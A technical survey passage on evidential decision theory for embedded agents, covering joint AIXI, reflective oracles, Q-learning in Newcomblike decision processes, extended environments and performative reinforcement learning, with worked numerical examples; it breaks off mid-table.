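SAEDT has since been used more than the other two theories. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of learning agents that predict their own actions and those of other agents, uses it to define a best response. The paper gives two reasons for preferring SAEDT to CDT. Conditioning on one's own action lets similar agents cooperate in ways that causal agents cannot, and SAEDT fits the large prediction models now in use, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. The paper sets SPEDT aside as hard to formalise in its setting and not closely related to those models. Its version of the rule that every action must have positive probability is called "grain of uncertainty". A broad class of hypotheses satisfies this rule easily, for instance by including a universe in which everything happens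 uniformly at random.

Wyeth and Hutter say that a variant of AIXI with a joint belief over actions and percepts follows a kind of SAEDT, but they find the rule somewhat short-sighted. The agent plans ahead, but it ignores the later decisions it intends to make when it predicts the next percept. They defined SPEDT for this reason.

Wyeth himself moved in the opposite direction in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), arguing that an agent that treats its future actions as uncertain should plan only one step ahead. His agent picks the current action with the highest expected future reward, using its model to predict its later actions. An SAEDT agent, as Everitt and colleagues define it, treats its next action as uncertain when gathering evidence, but plans its later actions as though it were sure to carry them out.

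This affects the choice in Newcomb with Looking. If the agent predicts its second action from μ, it expects to one-box in front of a full box and two-box in front of an empty one, with a 1% error in each case. Its expected payoff is then $500,500 whether or not it looks. Since it is indifferent, it may well look, and it will then two-box. An SAEDT agent avoids looking because it knows, when it makes that decision, that it will one-box if it doesn't look. Wyeth's agent could learn this from experience, but μ is fixed in the example.

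He gives a simpler illustration, "sink or swim", which he credits to a forum contributor. An agent wants to get to another island, swims very well, and would much rather stay where it is than drown. After jumping in, it could also choose to sink. The best policy is to jump and swim. An agent that predicts its own actions may doubt that it will swim and so may never jump, in which case it never learns that it would swim. If reaching the other island has a utility of 1, staying 0 and drowning −100, the agent jumps only if it is more than 99% sure that it will swim.

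Wyeth accepts this drawback because planning the whole future has one too. He describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident and must decide whether to enter a room where radiation can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. An agent that assumes it will carry out its plans keeps entering, each time planning to behave properly, while an agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it does not do what it intends in such rooms. Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself does nearly as well as the best planner, at least in a deterministic environment, but he has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts it is true as stated.

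## A universal agent that treats its own actions as evidence

Everitt and colleagues give their evidential agents a complete model μ of a world that includes the agent. AIXI instead starts from a weighted mixture of a very large class of hypotheses and learns from experience which of them predict well. Wyeth and Hutter combine the two approaches in an agent called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses assign probabilities to whole sequences of actions and percepts. This is the most direct way to include AIXI in its own model of the world. Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers had usually assumed this approach would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

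### How an action changes the weights

The class contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν_i over sequences a_1, e_1, a_2, e_2, and so on. Their weighted sum is the universal distribution ξ_U. To predict a percept, joint AIXI conditions this distribution on the history and the current action:

ξ^U(e_t | h_t, a_t) = ξ_U(h_t, a_t, e_t) / ξ_U(h_t, a_t).

It then plans with these predictions in the usual way, with alternating maxima and sums, which makes it a follower of SAEDT.

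The numerator is the sum over i of w_i × ν_i(h_t, a_t) × ν_i(e_t | h_t, a_t). The prediction is therefore an average of the individual predictions ν_i(e_t | h_t, a_t), in which hypothesis i has the weight

w_i × ν_i(h_t, a_t) / ξ_U(h_t, a_t).

By the chain rule, ν_i(h_t, a_t) is the product of ν_i(a_k | h_k) for each action up to step t and ν_i(e_k | h_k, a_k) for each percept before step t. AIXI's weights include only the percept factors. Joint AIXI's weights include both, so they also change when the agent acts, and a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than the mixture did.

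Take the fair and generous button machines again, each with weight 1/2. They differ only in that red always pays on the generous one. A joint hypothesis must also give a probability to each press. Suppose the generous hypothesis gives red probability 0.9 at every press and the fair hypothesis gives it 0.3, perhaps because the manufacturer tends to ship generous machines with agents that like red.

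If the agent presses red, the mixture's probability for that press is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the weight of the generous hypothesis rises to 0.45/0.6 = 3/4 before the machine has done anything. The agent expects a payment with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8, while AIXI expects one with probability 3/4. The weights then develop as follows:

| Event | Weight of "generous" in AIXI | Weight of "generous" in joint AIXI |
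|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent presses red | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Machine pays | 2/3 | 6/7 |
| Agent presses red again | 2/3 | 18/19 |

If the agent presses green first, joint AIXI lowers the weight of the generous hypothesis to 0.05/0.4 = 1/8. AIXI leaves it at 1/2, because green returns a blank on both machines. This difference can change which action the agent chooses. If the agent has only one press and can take a guaranteed payment of 0.8 instead, AIXI takes the payment and joint AIXI presses red. A causal decision theorist would object that pressing red does not make a machine generous.

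The action carries information here only because the hypotheses tie a type of agent to a type of machine. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a narrower mixture that pairs every policy with every environment and multiplies their weights, treating the two as independent. The action factors then cancel, and the percept predictions match those of AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. So joint AIXI's evidential reasoning comes from the correlated hypotheses in its larger class.

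Simplicity weights favour such hypotheses because, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two dissimilar ones. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, a world in which the opponent runs the same program takes perhaps 20 more bits to describe, and one in which the opponent runs an unrelated program of equal length takes 1,000 more. The first world therefore starts with 2^980 times the weight of the second. The paper proves that under a universal prior an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

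Correlated hypotheses also give joint AIXI a new way to one-box in Newcomb's problem. AIXI one-boxes only if it gives enough weight to programs that make the contents of the box depend on the action. Joint AIXI can also one-box because of programs in which the predictor fixed the contents long ago, provided that programs with a full box make one-boxing more probable than programs with an empty box do. With the usual payoffs, it one-boxes if its choice shifts the probability of a full box by more than 0.001. Suppose there are two hypotheses, one with a full box and one with an empty box, each with weight 1/2, and they give one-boxing probabilities of 0.51 and 0.50 respectively. The box is then full with probability 0.505 after one-boxing and 0.495 after two-boxing, a shift of about 0.01, which is ten times the threshold.

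### Planned actions do not count

Joint AIXI's percept predictor is a product of one-step predictions, and the predictions for each step sum to at most one, so it satisfies the weaker form of the chronological condition, for semimeasures. In the example, the first payment has probability 7/8 whichever button the agent intends to press next.

The same joint distribution also gives the probability of the first payment conditional on both presses. It is 0.95 for red followed by red, because a second red press is further evidence for the generous machine, and 0.65 for red followed by green. These are correct conditional probabilities, but the planning formula cannot use them, because the probabilities of a payment and a blank may not sum to 1 when the second press depends on the first result. If the policy is to press green after a payment and red after a blank, the two probabilities are 0.65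 and 0.05, which sum to 0.7. Under the opposite policy they are 0.95 and 0.35, which sum to 1.3. Joint AIXI avoids this problem by leaving its planned actions out of the condition.

However, this agent gains nothing in problems where the environment responds to a later choice. Before it reaches the transparent boxes, it does not treat its intention to one-box as evidence about what it will see. Once it has seen their contents, it takes both boxes, as AIXI does.

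### Failing to learn a copying machine

Adding actions to the hypotheses makes learning harder to guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a very simple environment, in which the percept is a reward of 0 or 1 that always equals the current action.

AIXI's mixture contains this environment with some fixed weight w, so the probability it assigns to the true sequence of percepts never falls below w, whatever the actions. If w is 1/1000, the mixture can give the true percept a probability of 1/2 or less at most nine times, because ten such steps would bring the product of the probabilities below 1/1000. Computer scientists say that the mixture dominates the environment, meaning that the mixture's probabilities never fall below a fixed fraction of the environment's. Guarantees that AIXI learns to predict depend on this dominance.

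Wyeth and Hutter prove that some sequence of actions makes joint AIXI's predictor assign the true percepts a probability that tends to zero. The result goes back to a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about ordinary sequence prediction. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) summarises the 2011 construction, in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and an adversary chooses the odd bits based on the universal distribution's predictions. The probability of the correct bit then stays below some fixed number smaller than one at infinitely many even positions. If the odd bits are actions and the even bits are percepts, the product of the percept probabilities tends to zero, so joint AIXI's predictor does not dominate AIXI's mixture.

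The action factors make this possible. A joint hypothesis that contains the copying rule also needs a rule for the actions. If it treats them as fair coin flips, it loses weight relative to any hypothesis that predicts the actions better. A rival that gives each action a probability of 0.9 gains a factor of 1.8 per step, or about 357 after ten steps, as long as it has predicted the percepts correctly so far, even though it may be wrong about the next percept.

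Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's predictor either, since evidence from actions should sometimes help. They also describe a third mixture that dominates both. It extracts the percept rule from every joint hypothesis and then updates the weights on percepts alone, as AIXI does. They find it fascinating because it includes both causal and evidential predictors but weights them by causal standards. A program may not be able to approximate this mixture from below, because the extracted rules involve quotients.

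Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose actions that stop it from learning. The harmful action sequence cannot be computable, and an adversary picks it, whereas joint AIXI picks its actions to get reward. In the copying environment, the best policy is to always choose 1, and the universal distribution learns to predict the resulting sequence of ones. But joint AIXI's policy is not lower semicomputable, so it lies outside the agent's hypothesis class, and the usual convergence theorems do not apply.

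Normalisation is a partial repair. The probabilities that ξ_U assigns to the possible next symbols may sum to less than one, and normalisation divides each by their sum. If the correct percept has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, the normalised probability of the correct one is 0.6/0.61, or about 0.98. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the normalised distribution learns every computable deterministic pattern at selected positions, even if an adversary chooses everything else. For the copying machine, this means that joint AIXI's missing probability goes to the possibility that no percept will come, not to the wrong percept.

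Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a normalised joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class that never stops sending percepts, for any sequence of actions. The theorem doesn't include a bound on how long this takes, whereas AIXI has a bound on its total expected error.

The deterministic restriction matters even for the button machine. Payments after green are a function of the history, so the normalised predictor learns them if the agent presses green infinitely often. Payments after red are random. It is an open problem whether the predictor learns that they come half the time, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that it does. They would like to prove the stronger result that the predictor converges quickly along the agent's own history in every environment in AIXI's class.

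### Reflective oracles

Much of the difficulty disappears if programs may consult a reflective oracle. As *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) defines it, this imaginary device answers whether a given probabilistic program, which may consult the same oracle, produces a certain output with a probability above a given number. A program could therefore query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to print 1, and then do the opposite. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain how to avoid this apparent paradox in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above the number and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. For the contrary program, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program prints 1 with probability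 exactly 1/2. If a program might run forever, the oracle answers as though the missing probability belonged to the possible outputs, so every semimeasure becomes a proper probability measure.

Unlike an ordinary program, one with the oracle can always find the one-step probabilities of such a measure, by querying whether a probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries determine it to within a thousandth. The percept half of any joint hypothesis is therefore an environment in the corresponding class, and any policy and environment in the classes combine into a joint hypothesis. Wyeth uses this to show that the joint mixture and the product of separate mixtures for actions and percepts agree up to a constant factor. The joint mixture's percept predictor then dominates the separate mixture over environments, so no sequence of actions can stop it from learning to copy.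 This dominance fails for ordinary joint AIXI.

A program with access to the oracle can also reproduce the agent's own behaviour, by comparing the values of two actions and choosing at random if they are equal. The agent then belongs to its own hypothesis class, a property that game theorists call a grain of truth, and its predictions of its actual history converge to the true probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gets the same property by using a universal predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

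Kusum's paper settles the stochastic case for predictors with a reflective oracle. Given a computable rule that assigns probabilities only at selected positions, she builds a hypothesis that follows the rule at those positions and repeats the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. With the oracle, this hypothesis is in the class, so the predictor dominates it. The hypothesis and the predictor differ only at the selected positions, so the rule can do better there by only a limited amount in total. If the rule takes K bits to describe, the expected sum of the squared errors at those positions is at most (K + C) × ln 2 / 2, where C is a constant.

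Kusum's result is about bit sequences, not agents, but it carries over to agents if the percepts are the selected positions. The predictor learns that red yields a reward half the time, whatever chooses the actions. The predictor and the comparison hypothesis make the same forecasts of the actions, so the action factors that caused the trouble for joint AIXI cancel. The stochastic question remains open for the ordinary universal distribution.

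Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate their answers ever more closely, but without bounding the remaining error. The resulting agents are still idealisations with unlimited computing power.

Beliefs that agree up to a constant factor can also lead to different choices. In a single Newcomb's problem, a constant factor of a thousand is enough to change the decision. Wyeth describes the difference between joint and separate beliefs as an inductive bias that experience can remove, but experience corrects only the predictions that the agent's actions test.

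Wyeth also considers an agent that reads its own source code and becomes almost certain what it will do. No finite history has probability zero under the mixture, so the agent can always condition on an improbable action, but Wyeth leaves open what happens when the action's probability is very close to zero. Suppose one hypothesis has weight 0.999 and gives one-boxing a probability of one in a million, while another has weight 0.001 and gives it a probability of one half. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the second hypothesis's weight to about 0.998. The agent's estimate of the reward for one-boxing then comes almost entirely from the hypothesis it had considered about a thousand times less likely.

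## Value learning when the environment responds to the policy

Joint AIXI plans with explicit hypotheses about the world, but most reinforcement learning programs used in practice are simpler. They estimate the reward that follows each action, update that estimate after each reward, and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues asked what policies such value-based learners end up with if the reward depends on the learner's policy as well as its action.

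In a Newcomblike decision process (NDP), a transition function T(s, a, π) gives the next state s' and a reward function R(s, a, s', π) gives the reward. Both may be random. The policy π is the learner's current table of action probabilities for each state, which changes as the learner learns. There are finitely many states and actions, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards.

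### Drivers who exploit cautious cars

Suppose a company wants to know whether its autonomous cars should drive carefully or aggressively. Each car picks a style at random every morning, and other drivers cannot tell which. Careful driving leads to fewer accidents but somewhat longer trips, and the company judges it better overall. The company then puts careful cars on every road. Other drivers learn from the news or experience that these cars rarely take risks, so they cut in front of them and ignore their right of way. Trips now take much longer than in the experiment, and part of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports that people already bully timid autonomous cars like this.

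The experiment compared two actions while the expectations of other drivers stayed the same, but deployment changed those expectations. Recommendation systems have a similar problem. A viewer who would enjoy a cat video may skip it because she knows that watching it would make the system fill her page with cats, so the success of one recommendation depends on the system's whole policy. Bell and colleagues think that most real settings depend only partly on the policy; most of a car's surroundings, for example, respond only to what the car does.

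### The Newcomb bandit

A bandit is a problem with a single state, which the learner plays over and over. In Bell and colleagues' bandit version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with the same probability p with which the agent one-boxes. The payoffs are:

| | Predictor forecasts one-boxing (probability p) | Predictor forecasts two-boxing (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
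| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 15 | 5 |

One-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p, so the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10, but two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing at every value of p. In the driving example, two-boxing corresponds to the manoeuvre that lets other drivers cut in at no risk to themselves.

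A value-based learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, its estimate of the discounted reward that follows if it takes a in s. Q-learning, a standard method, updates the estimate after each reward r and move to s':

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × highest Q(s', a')).

The learning rate α sets how much a single reward changes the estimate Q(a). Bell and colleagues normally set γ to 0 in bandits, so Q(a) is a running average of the rewards from action a. If the estimate for two-boxing is 5 and α is 0.1, a reward of 15 raises the estimate to 6.

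The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate Q(a), except that with a small probability ε it tries another one. A softmax learner gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β). It spreads its choices when the temperature β is high and concentrates on the action with the highest estimate as β falls.

Suppose a softmax learner starts by one-boxing with probability p = 1/2. Its estimates approach the true values, which are 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, and at a temperature of 5 it then one-boxes with probability 0.27. The true values drop to 2.7 and 7.7, which are still 5 apart, so p stays at 0.27 until the temperature falls. At a temperature of 1, p is 0.007. The average reward falls from 7.5 to 5.03, although the learner estimates both values correctly at each stage.

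This depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecast the action itself, one-boxing would pay more at every p, and the same learner would discover that.

### Ratifiable policies

The result in the Newcomb bandit is a special case of a general theorem. Let q_π(a | s) be the true value of taking action a in state s and then following π, in the environment that π produces. Bell and colleagues call π strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest q_π available in its state. The term comes from the view in philosophy that a decision is rational only if the act it selects has the highest expected utility, given that one has made that decision. In an NDP, the policy corresponds to the decision and the sampled action to the act.

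Theorem 2 of Bell and colleagues assumes that, in the limit, the learner takes only the actions with the highest estimated values, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under the limit policy. Any policy it converges to is then strongly ratifiable on the states it visits infinitely often. If the limit policy kept taking an action that was worse, under that policy, than another, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and the learner would stop taking the worse action. They also show that Q-learning and two of its relatives satisfy the second assumption if the environment's response varies continuously with the policy, the learner tries every action infinitely often, and its learning rates are suitable.

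In the Newcomb bandit, only pure two-boxing is ratifiable, because its expected reward is 5 higher than one-boxing's under every policy. In Death in Damascus, let x be the probability of staying. The expected reward is 10(1 − x) for staying and 10x for fleeing, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy. An environment can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent who draws from the same policy, and both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, with expected rewards of 2, 1 and 2/3. Theorem 2 does not rule out a learner settling on any of the three.

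Theorem 3 guarantees that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the response is continuous. The proof applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the map that sends each policy π to the set of all policies that use only the best actions under q_π. Continuity ensures that some policy belongs to its own set, and such a policy is strongly ratifiable. Without continuity, a strongly ratifiable policy may not exist. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the agent is at least as likely to stay as to flee, and to Aleppo otherwise. Whatever the policy, Death waits in a city where the agent goes with positive probability, and the agent would earn a reward of 10 in the other city. Bell and colleagues consider continuity realistic because an environment with the agent's source code may have no practical way to extract exact probabilities and will estimate them by running the code. If Death runs the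 program eleven times and goes to the city it chose most often, the probability that Death goes to each city varies smoothly with the agent's policy.

Theorem 2 requires accurate estimates even for actions that the limit policy does not take, so in general the learner has to keep exploring. Without exploration, Theorem 5 gives only weak ratifiability, which means that the actions the policy takes all have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing, where a learner that never tries two-boxing never learns that it yields more reward.

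Some optimal policies are not even weakly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues give a bandit in which action a_1 has reward 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² and a_2 has reward −100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of choosing a_1. Both rewards fall as p moves away from 1/2, but the reward for a_1 is always 1 higher. The optimal policy has p = 0.505 and an expected reward of about 0.50. The only strongly ratifiable policy always chooses a_1, which gives a reward of −24. If a learner that explores forever converges in this bandit, its expected reward converges to −24.

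### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner favours one of the two cities at any time, so it can never mix evenly, and by Theorem 2 its policy cannot converge to any other policy.

A softmax learner can follow a mixed policy. Bell and colleagues tested one on an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If x is now the probability of fleeing, the expected reward is 10 − 5x in Aleppo and 10x in Damascus. These are equal at x = 2/3, which is also the optimal policy and earns 6.67. They ran the learner for 5,000 steps with the temperature falling as n^(−c) at step n, and repeated this 20,000 times for most values of c. The learner converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough. If the temperature falls too fast, the learner can end up always choosing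 Aleppo, for a reward of 5.

Slow cooling does not always help. In the Repellor problem, which Bell and colleagues built for this purpose, there are three actions and the expected reward for a_i is

π(a_(i+1)) + 4 × 13³ × π(a_i) × product over j of (π(a_j) − 1/4).

Here a_4 means a_1, and the second term counts only if every action has a probability of at least 1/4. Mixing evenly is the only ratifiable policy, and it gives an expected reward of about 2.03. If the learner drifts to probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, the three actions give about 2.03, 1.84 and 1.88. The learner then shifts further toward a_1, which it already slightly prefers, and away from the even mix. Once some probability falls below 1/4, the second term vanishes and a_i gives only π(a_(i+1)). A learner that mostly plays a_1 then shifts toward a_3, then a_2, then a_1 again. No policy in this region has an expected reward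 above 1/3.

Theorem 6 proves that the policy almost surely never converges in this problem. Its main condition is that tiny differences between estimates eventually produce differences in probability that are larger by an unbounded factor. A softmax learner meets this condition if its temperature goes to zero. To keep the even mix, such a learner would need its estimates to get ever closer to equal, but every small tilt in the policy pushes them apart.

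Bell and colleagues suspect, but could not prove, that the agent also fails to converge when it plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that samples its moves from the agent's own policy. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Their five simulated softmax runs are consistent with the conjecture. Failing to converge is not a bad outcome here, because the only ratifiable policy, the even mix, is also the worst. Wins and losses are equally likely against such an opponent, so a policy's expected reward is −9 times its probability of winning, which gives 0 for any deterministic policy and −3 for the even mix.

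### Long-run frequencies

A learner whose policy keeps changing may still take each action a stable fraction of the time. Bell and colleagues derive conditions on these fractions for bandits, with learners that become deterministic in the limit, such as ε-greedy learners with a shrinking ε. Let q_a(b) be the reward for action b when the policy is to always take a. All actions a that the learner keeps taking a positive fraction of the time must have the same q_a(a) (Theorem 7). If there are several such actions, then for each one, a, there must be another action b with q_a(b) ≥ q_a(a) (Theorem 8), since otherwise a learner that mostly takes a would never switch away from it.

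Death in Damascus satisfies both conditions, since q_a(a) is 0 in both cities and the other city always gives a reward of 10. An ε-greedy learner may therefore divide its time between the two. Even an equal split earns it close to nothing, because at each moment Death can foresee where it is about to go. An agent that flips a coin each day also spends half its days in each city, but earns 5 a day on average.

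Theorem 9 concerns an action that the learner tries infinitely often but whose frequency goes to zero. If the learner explores this action mostly while playing its usual actions, then the action must either look no better than a usual one at those times or be worse than the usual ones when the learner plays it all the time. The paper does not discuss a consequence that the second possibility has for the Newcomb bandit.

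Suppose an ε-greedy learner averages all past payments for each action, explores 1% of the time and has been earning 10 a round by one-boxing. This example ignores the small effect of ε on the forecast. An exploratory two-boxing pays 15, so the learner switches to two-boxing. The predictor then forecasts two-boxing, and the next two rounds pay 5 each. This lowers the average for two-boxing to about 8.3, and the learner switches back. From then on, each exploratory 15 leads to roughly one more round of two-boxing, which pays 5. The learner two-boxes in about 2% of rounds and earns close to 10 a round. Its policy never converges, so Theorem 2 does not apply.

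The learner does well because its average mixes payments from two different environments, which happens to make two-boxing look about as good as one-boxing. The same learner earns about 5 if it starts out two-boxing, because the box is then almost always empty when it tries one-boxing.

### Environments that run the agent

The predictors in NDPs respond to the learner's current action probabilities, whereas the extended environments of Alexander and colleagues have access to the whole learner. An extended environment is a function μ(π, history) that returns the next percept, where π is the agent's complete rule from histories to actions, including how it learns. It is a deterministic policy-dependent environment, and its percepts can depend on what the agent would do in situations that never occur. Suppose one agent chooses a after every history, and a second agent does the same unless it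 has already chosen b, in which case it chooses b again. Both agents only ever choose a, but an environment that gives an initial reward of 1 only to agents that would choose a after having chosen b rewards the first agent and not the second.

One of their test environments, Tempting Button, shows a button in a random quarter of the rounds. In those rounds, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing the button and −1 for not pushing it. In the other rounds, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment simulates a copy of the agent to find out whether it would push a button if there were one, and gives a reward of −1 if it would and 1 if it would not. An agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per round, and one that never pushes averages 0.5.

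Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. An agent that pushes with a fixed probability x, in simulation and in reality, averages 0.5 − x, which gives the last column:

| Learner | Average reward per round | Pushing probability that would give this average |
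|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 0.95 |
| DQN | −0.467 | 0.97 |
| A2C | −0.498 | 1.00 |
| PPO | −0.242 | 0.74 |

All four do worse than an agent that flips a coin, which would average 0. This is expected of Q-learning, given Theorem 2. Whenever there is a button, pushing it gives 2 more reward than not pushing, so pushing is the only ratifiable choice. The penalty comes in rounds where the learner's actions have no effect, so its value estimates for pushing never include that penalty.

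In another environment, the agent gets a reward of 1 for acting as it would have if all its rewards so far had been zero, and −1 otherwise. To run such tests, the environment receives the agent's code, creates an untrained copy and trains it alongside the agent on the altered history. This works only if copies trained the same way act the same way, so Alexander and colleagues modified DQN and PPO to meet this condition.

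Alexander and colleagues also propose a modification that can be applied to any agent, which they call the reality check. Before acting, the agent checks that it would have taken each past action in its history. If not, it repeats its first action forever. This never affects its behaviour on a real history. But a copy that has learned from zeroed rewards will eventually disagree with the recorded actions and start repeating its first action. The environment then rewards the agent for taking its first action, which is easy to learn. To make the tests harder, they combined two extended environments with CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. The agent chooses between two identical joysticks and receives a penalty for using the wrong one. Over 10,000 episodes and ten seeds, the reality check significantly improved both DQN and PPO.

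This is rather weak evidence of self-reflection, since the agent succeeds by making its simulated copy trivial to predict. It also doesn't help in Tempting Button, where the simulated history differs from the real one only in its latest observation. All the past actions therefore pass the check, and the copy pushes the button as before.

Alexander and colleagues would ideally measure an agent's self-reflection by adding up its total reward in every computable extended environment with bounded rewards, weighting each environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)) as in AIXI's mixture. This measure depends on the choice of universal machine, and no program can compute it. They concede that one could contrive environments that punish agents for freezing, and a universal machine on which those environments have short programs would reverse the ranking.

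### Stable and optimal policies

Researchers in machine learning came to the same problem from prediction. A bank's model of who will repay a loan influences who gets a loan and on what terms, which changes the data for the next model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends this idea to agents. Deploying a policy π produces a Markov decision process M(π) with its own transitions and rewards. The paper defines two goals. A performatively optimal policy gets the highest return when each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces. A performatively stable policy π gets the highest return of any policy in M(π), with the environment held fixed.

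In one example, a policy chooses a with probability θ and b otherwise, where a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ for some ε below 1/4. Always choosing b is stable and earns 1/2 per step. The expected reward per step is 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 + ε/8. The stable policy therefore loses only ε/8 per step in this example, whereas in the Newcomb bandit the stable policy earns 5 and the optimal one earns 10.

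Mandal and colleagues mention Bell and colleagues as a possible exception to the lack of earlier work, but say that Bell and colleagues' random mapping does not lead to a notion of equilibrium. This second claim seems mistaken, because in a fixed Markov decision process, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when it takes only actions that have the highest value under that policy. A policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state is therefore performatively stable, and a stable policy is ratifiable in every state it reaches. Theorem 3 already proved that such policies exist when the environment's response is continuous.

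What Mandal and colleagues add is a proof that a common practice reaches a stable policy. In repeated retraining, one deploys a policy, waits for the environment to respond, finds the best policy for the new environment, and deploys that. They assume that transitions and rewards change by at most a constant multiple of the change in the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted time it spends on each state and action. They also subtract a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies, which favours policies that spread their time. Retraining then converges if λ exceeds

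12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states and ε_r and ε_p are the constants for rewards and transitions. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both constants at 0.01, λ has to exceed about two million. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would overwhelm it. The condition is sufficient and retraining may well work with less, but the theorem gives little assurance in such a case.

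The penalty also changes which policy is stable. In the Newcomb bandit, retraining with a penalty λ above 5 leads to one-boxing with probability 1/2 − 5/(2λ). With λ = 10 this probability is 1/4, and the policy earns 6.25. This is more than the stable policy earns without the penalty, but only because the penalty moves the policy towards an even mix of the two actions and one-boxing happens to be the better one.

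*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models an environment that adjusts to the deployed policy gradually rather than at once. The next environment depends on both the policy and the previous environment. For example, drivers may take months to notice that a type of car drives cautiously.

### When no single policy is stable

If the environment's response to the policy jumps, retraining can cycle. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, observe that such jumps are common when someone acts on a prediction only if it exceeds a threshold, and give an example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining also cycles in the version of Death in Damascus with a threshold, because the best answer to a policy of staying is to flee, and the best answer to a policy of fleeing is to stay.

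Farina and Perdomo's remedy is to randomise over models and require only that no single alternative do better on average against the same responses. For Death with the threshold, suppose the agent draws a policy each day, with equal probability, from two that stay with probability 0.50 and 0.49. Death goes to Damascus when the agent draws the first policy and to Aleppo when it draws the second. The agent earns 5 with the first and 4.9 with the second, or 4.95 on average. Any fixed alternative would earn 5 on average against the same movements of Death, so the shortfall is 0.05. Bringing the two policies closer together makes the shortfall arbitrarily small.

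Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, found that this remedy no longer works in general once actions have consequences over several steps. His counterexample is a chain of stages with two actions at each. The first action is always safe in one version of the environment and the second is always safe in the other, and the environment becomes whichever version is worse for the deployed policy. Suppose there are two stages and the unsafe action is always fatal. If y_1 and y_2 are the probabilities of taking the first action at each stage, the agent survives with probability y_1 × y_2 in one version and (1 − y_1) × (1 − y_2) in the other. The smaller of these is at most 1/4. Whatever mixture the agent uses, one of the two constant policies, "always the first action" or "always the second", survives at least half the time, so some alternative always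 has a survival probability at least 1/4 higher.

Mandal therefore defines a weaker condition, local stability, which requires only that no small change to the policy would help. In the example, suppose the agent mixes evenly at both stages and faces each version half the time. Always taking the first action at one stage raises survival from 1/4 to 1/2 in one version and lowers it to 0 in the other, so the average does not change. Always taking it at both stages raises survival to 1 in one version and lowers it to 0 in the other, an average gain of 1/4, but local stability does not consider this larger change.

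Mandal's algorithm can always find a mixture that is nearly locally stable. It multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's current value and with how often the agent visits the state. The average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T deployments, however strongly the environment responds. His guarantee for global stability requires the transition probabilities to stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference, and it still leaves a remainder of γ × ε_P / (1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01 the remainder is 9, when no policy can earn more than 10. In that case his lower bound on the unavoidable shortfall, for a learner that sees only a limited number of its own trajectories, is about 0.01, so the unavoidable shortfall may be much smaller than 9.

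The approaches differ mainly in what they let the environment respond to:

| Approach | What the environment responds to | Main restriction on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | The learner's current action probabilities | Continuity, for a ratifiable policy to exist |
| Mandal and colleagues | The deployed policy, at once | Change in proportion to the change in the policy |
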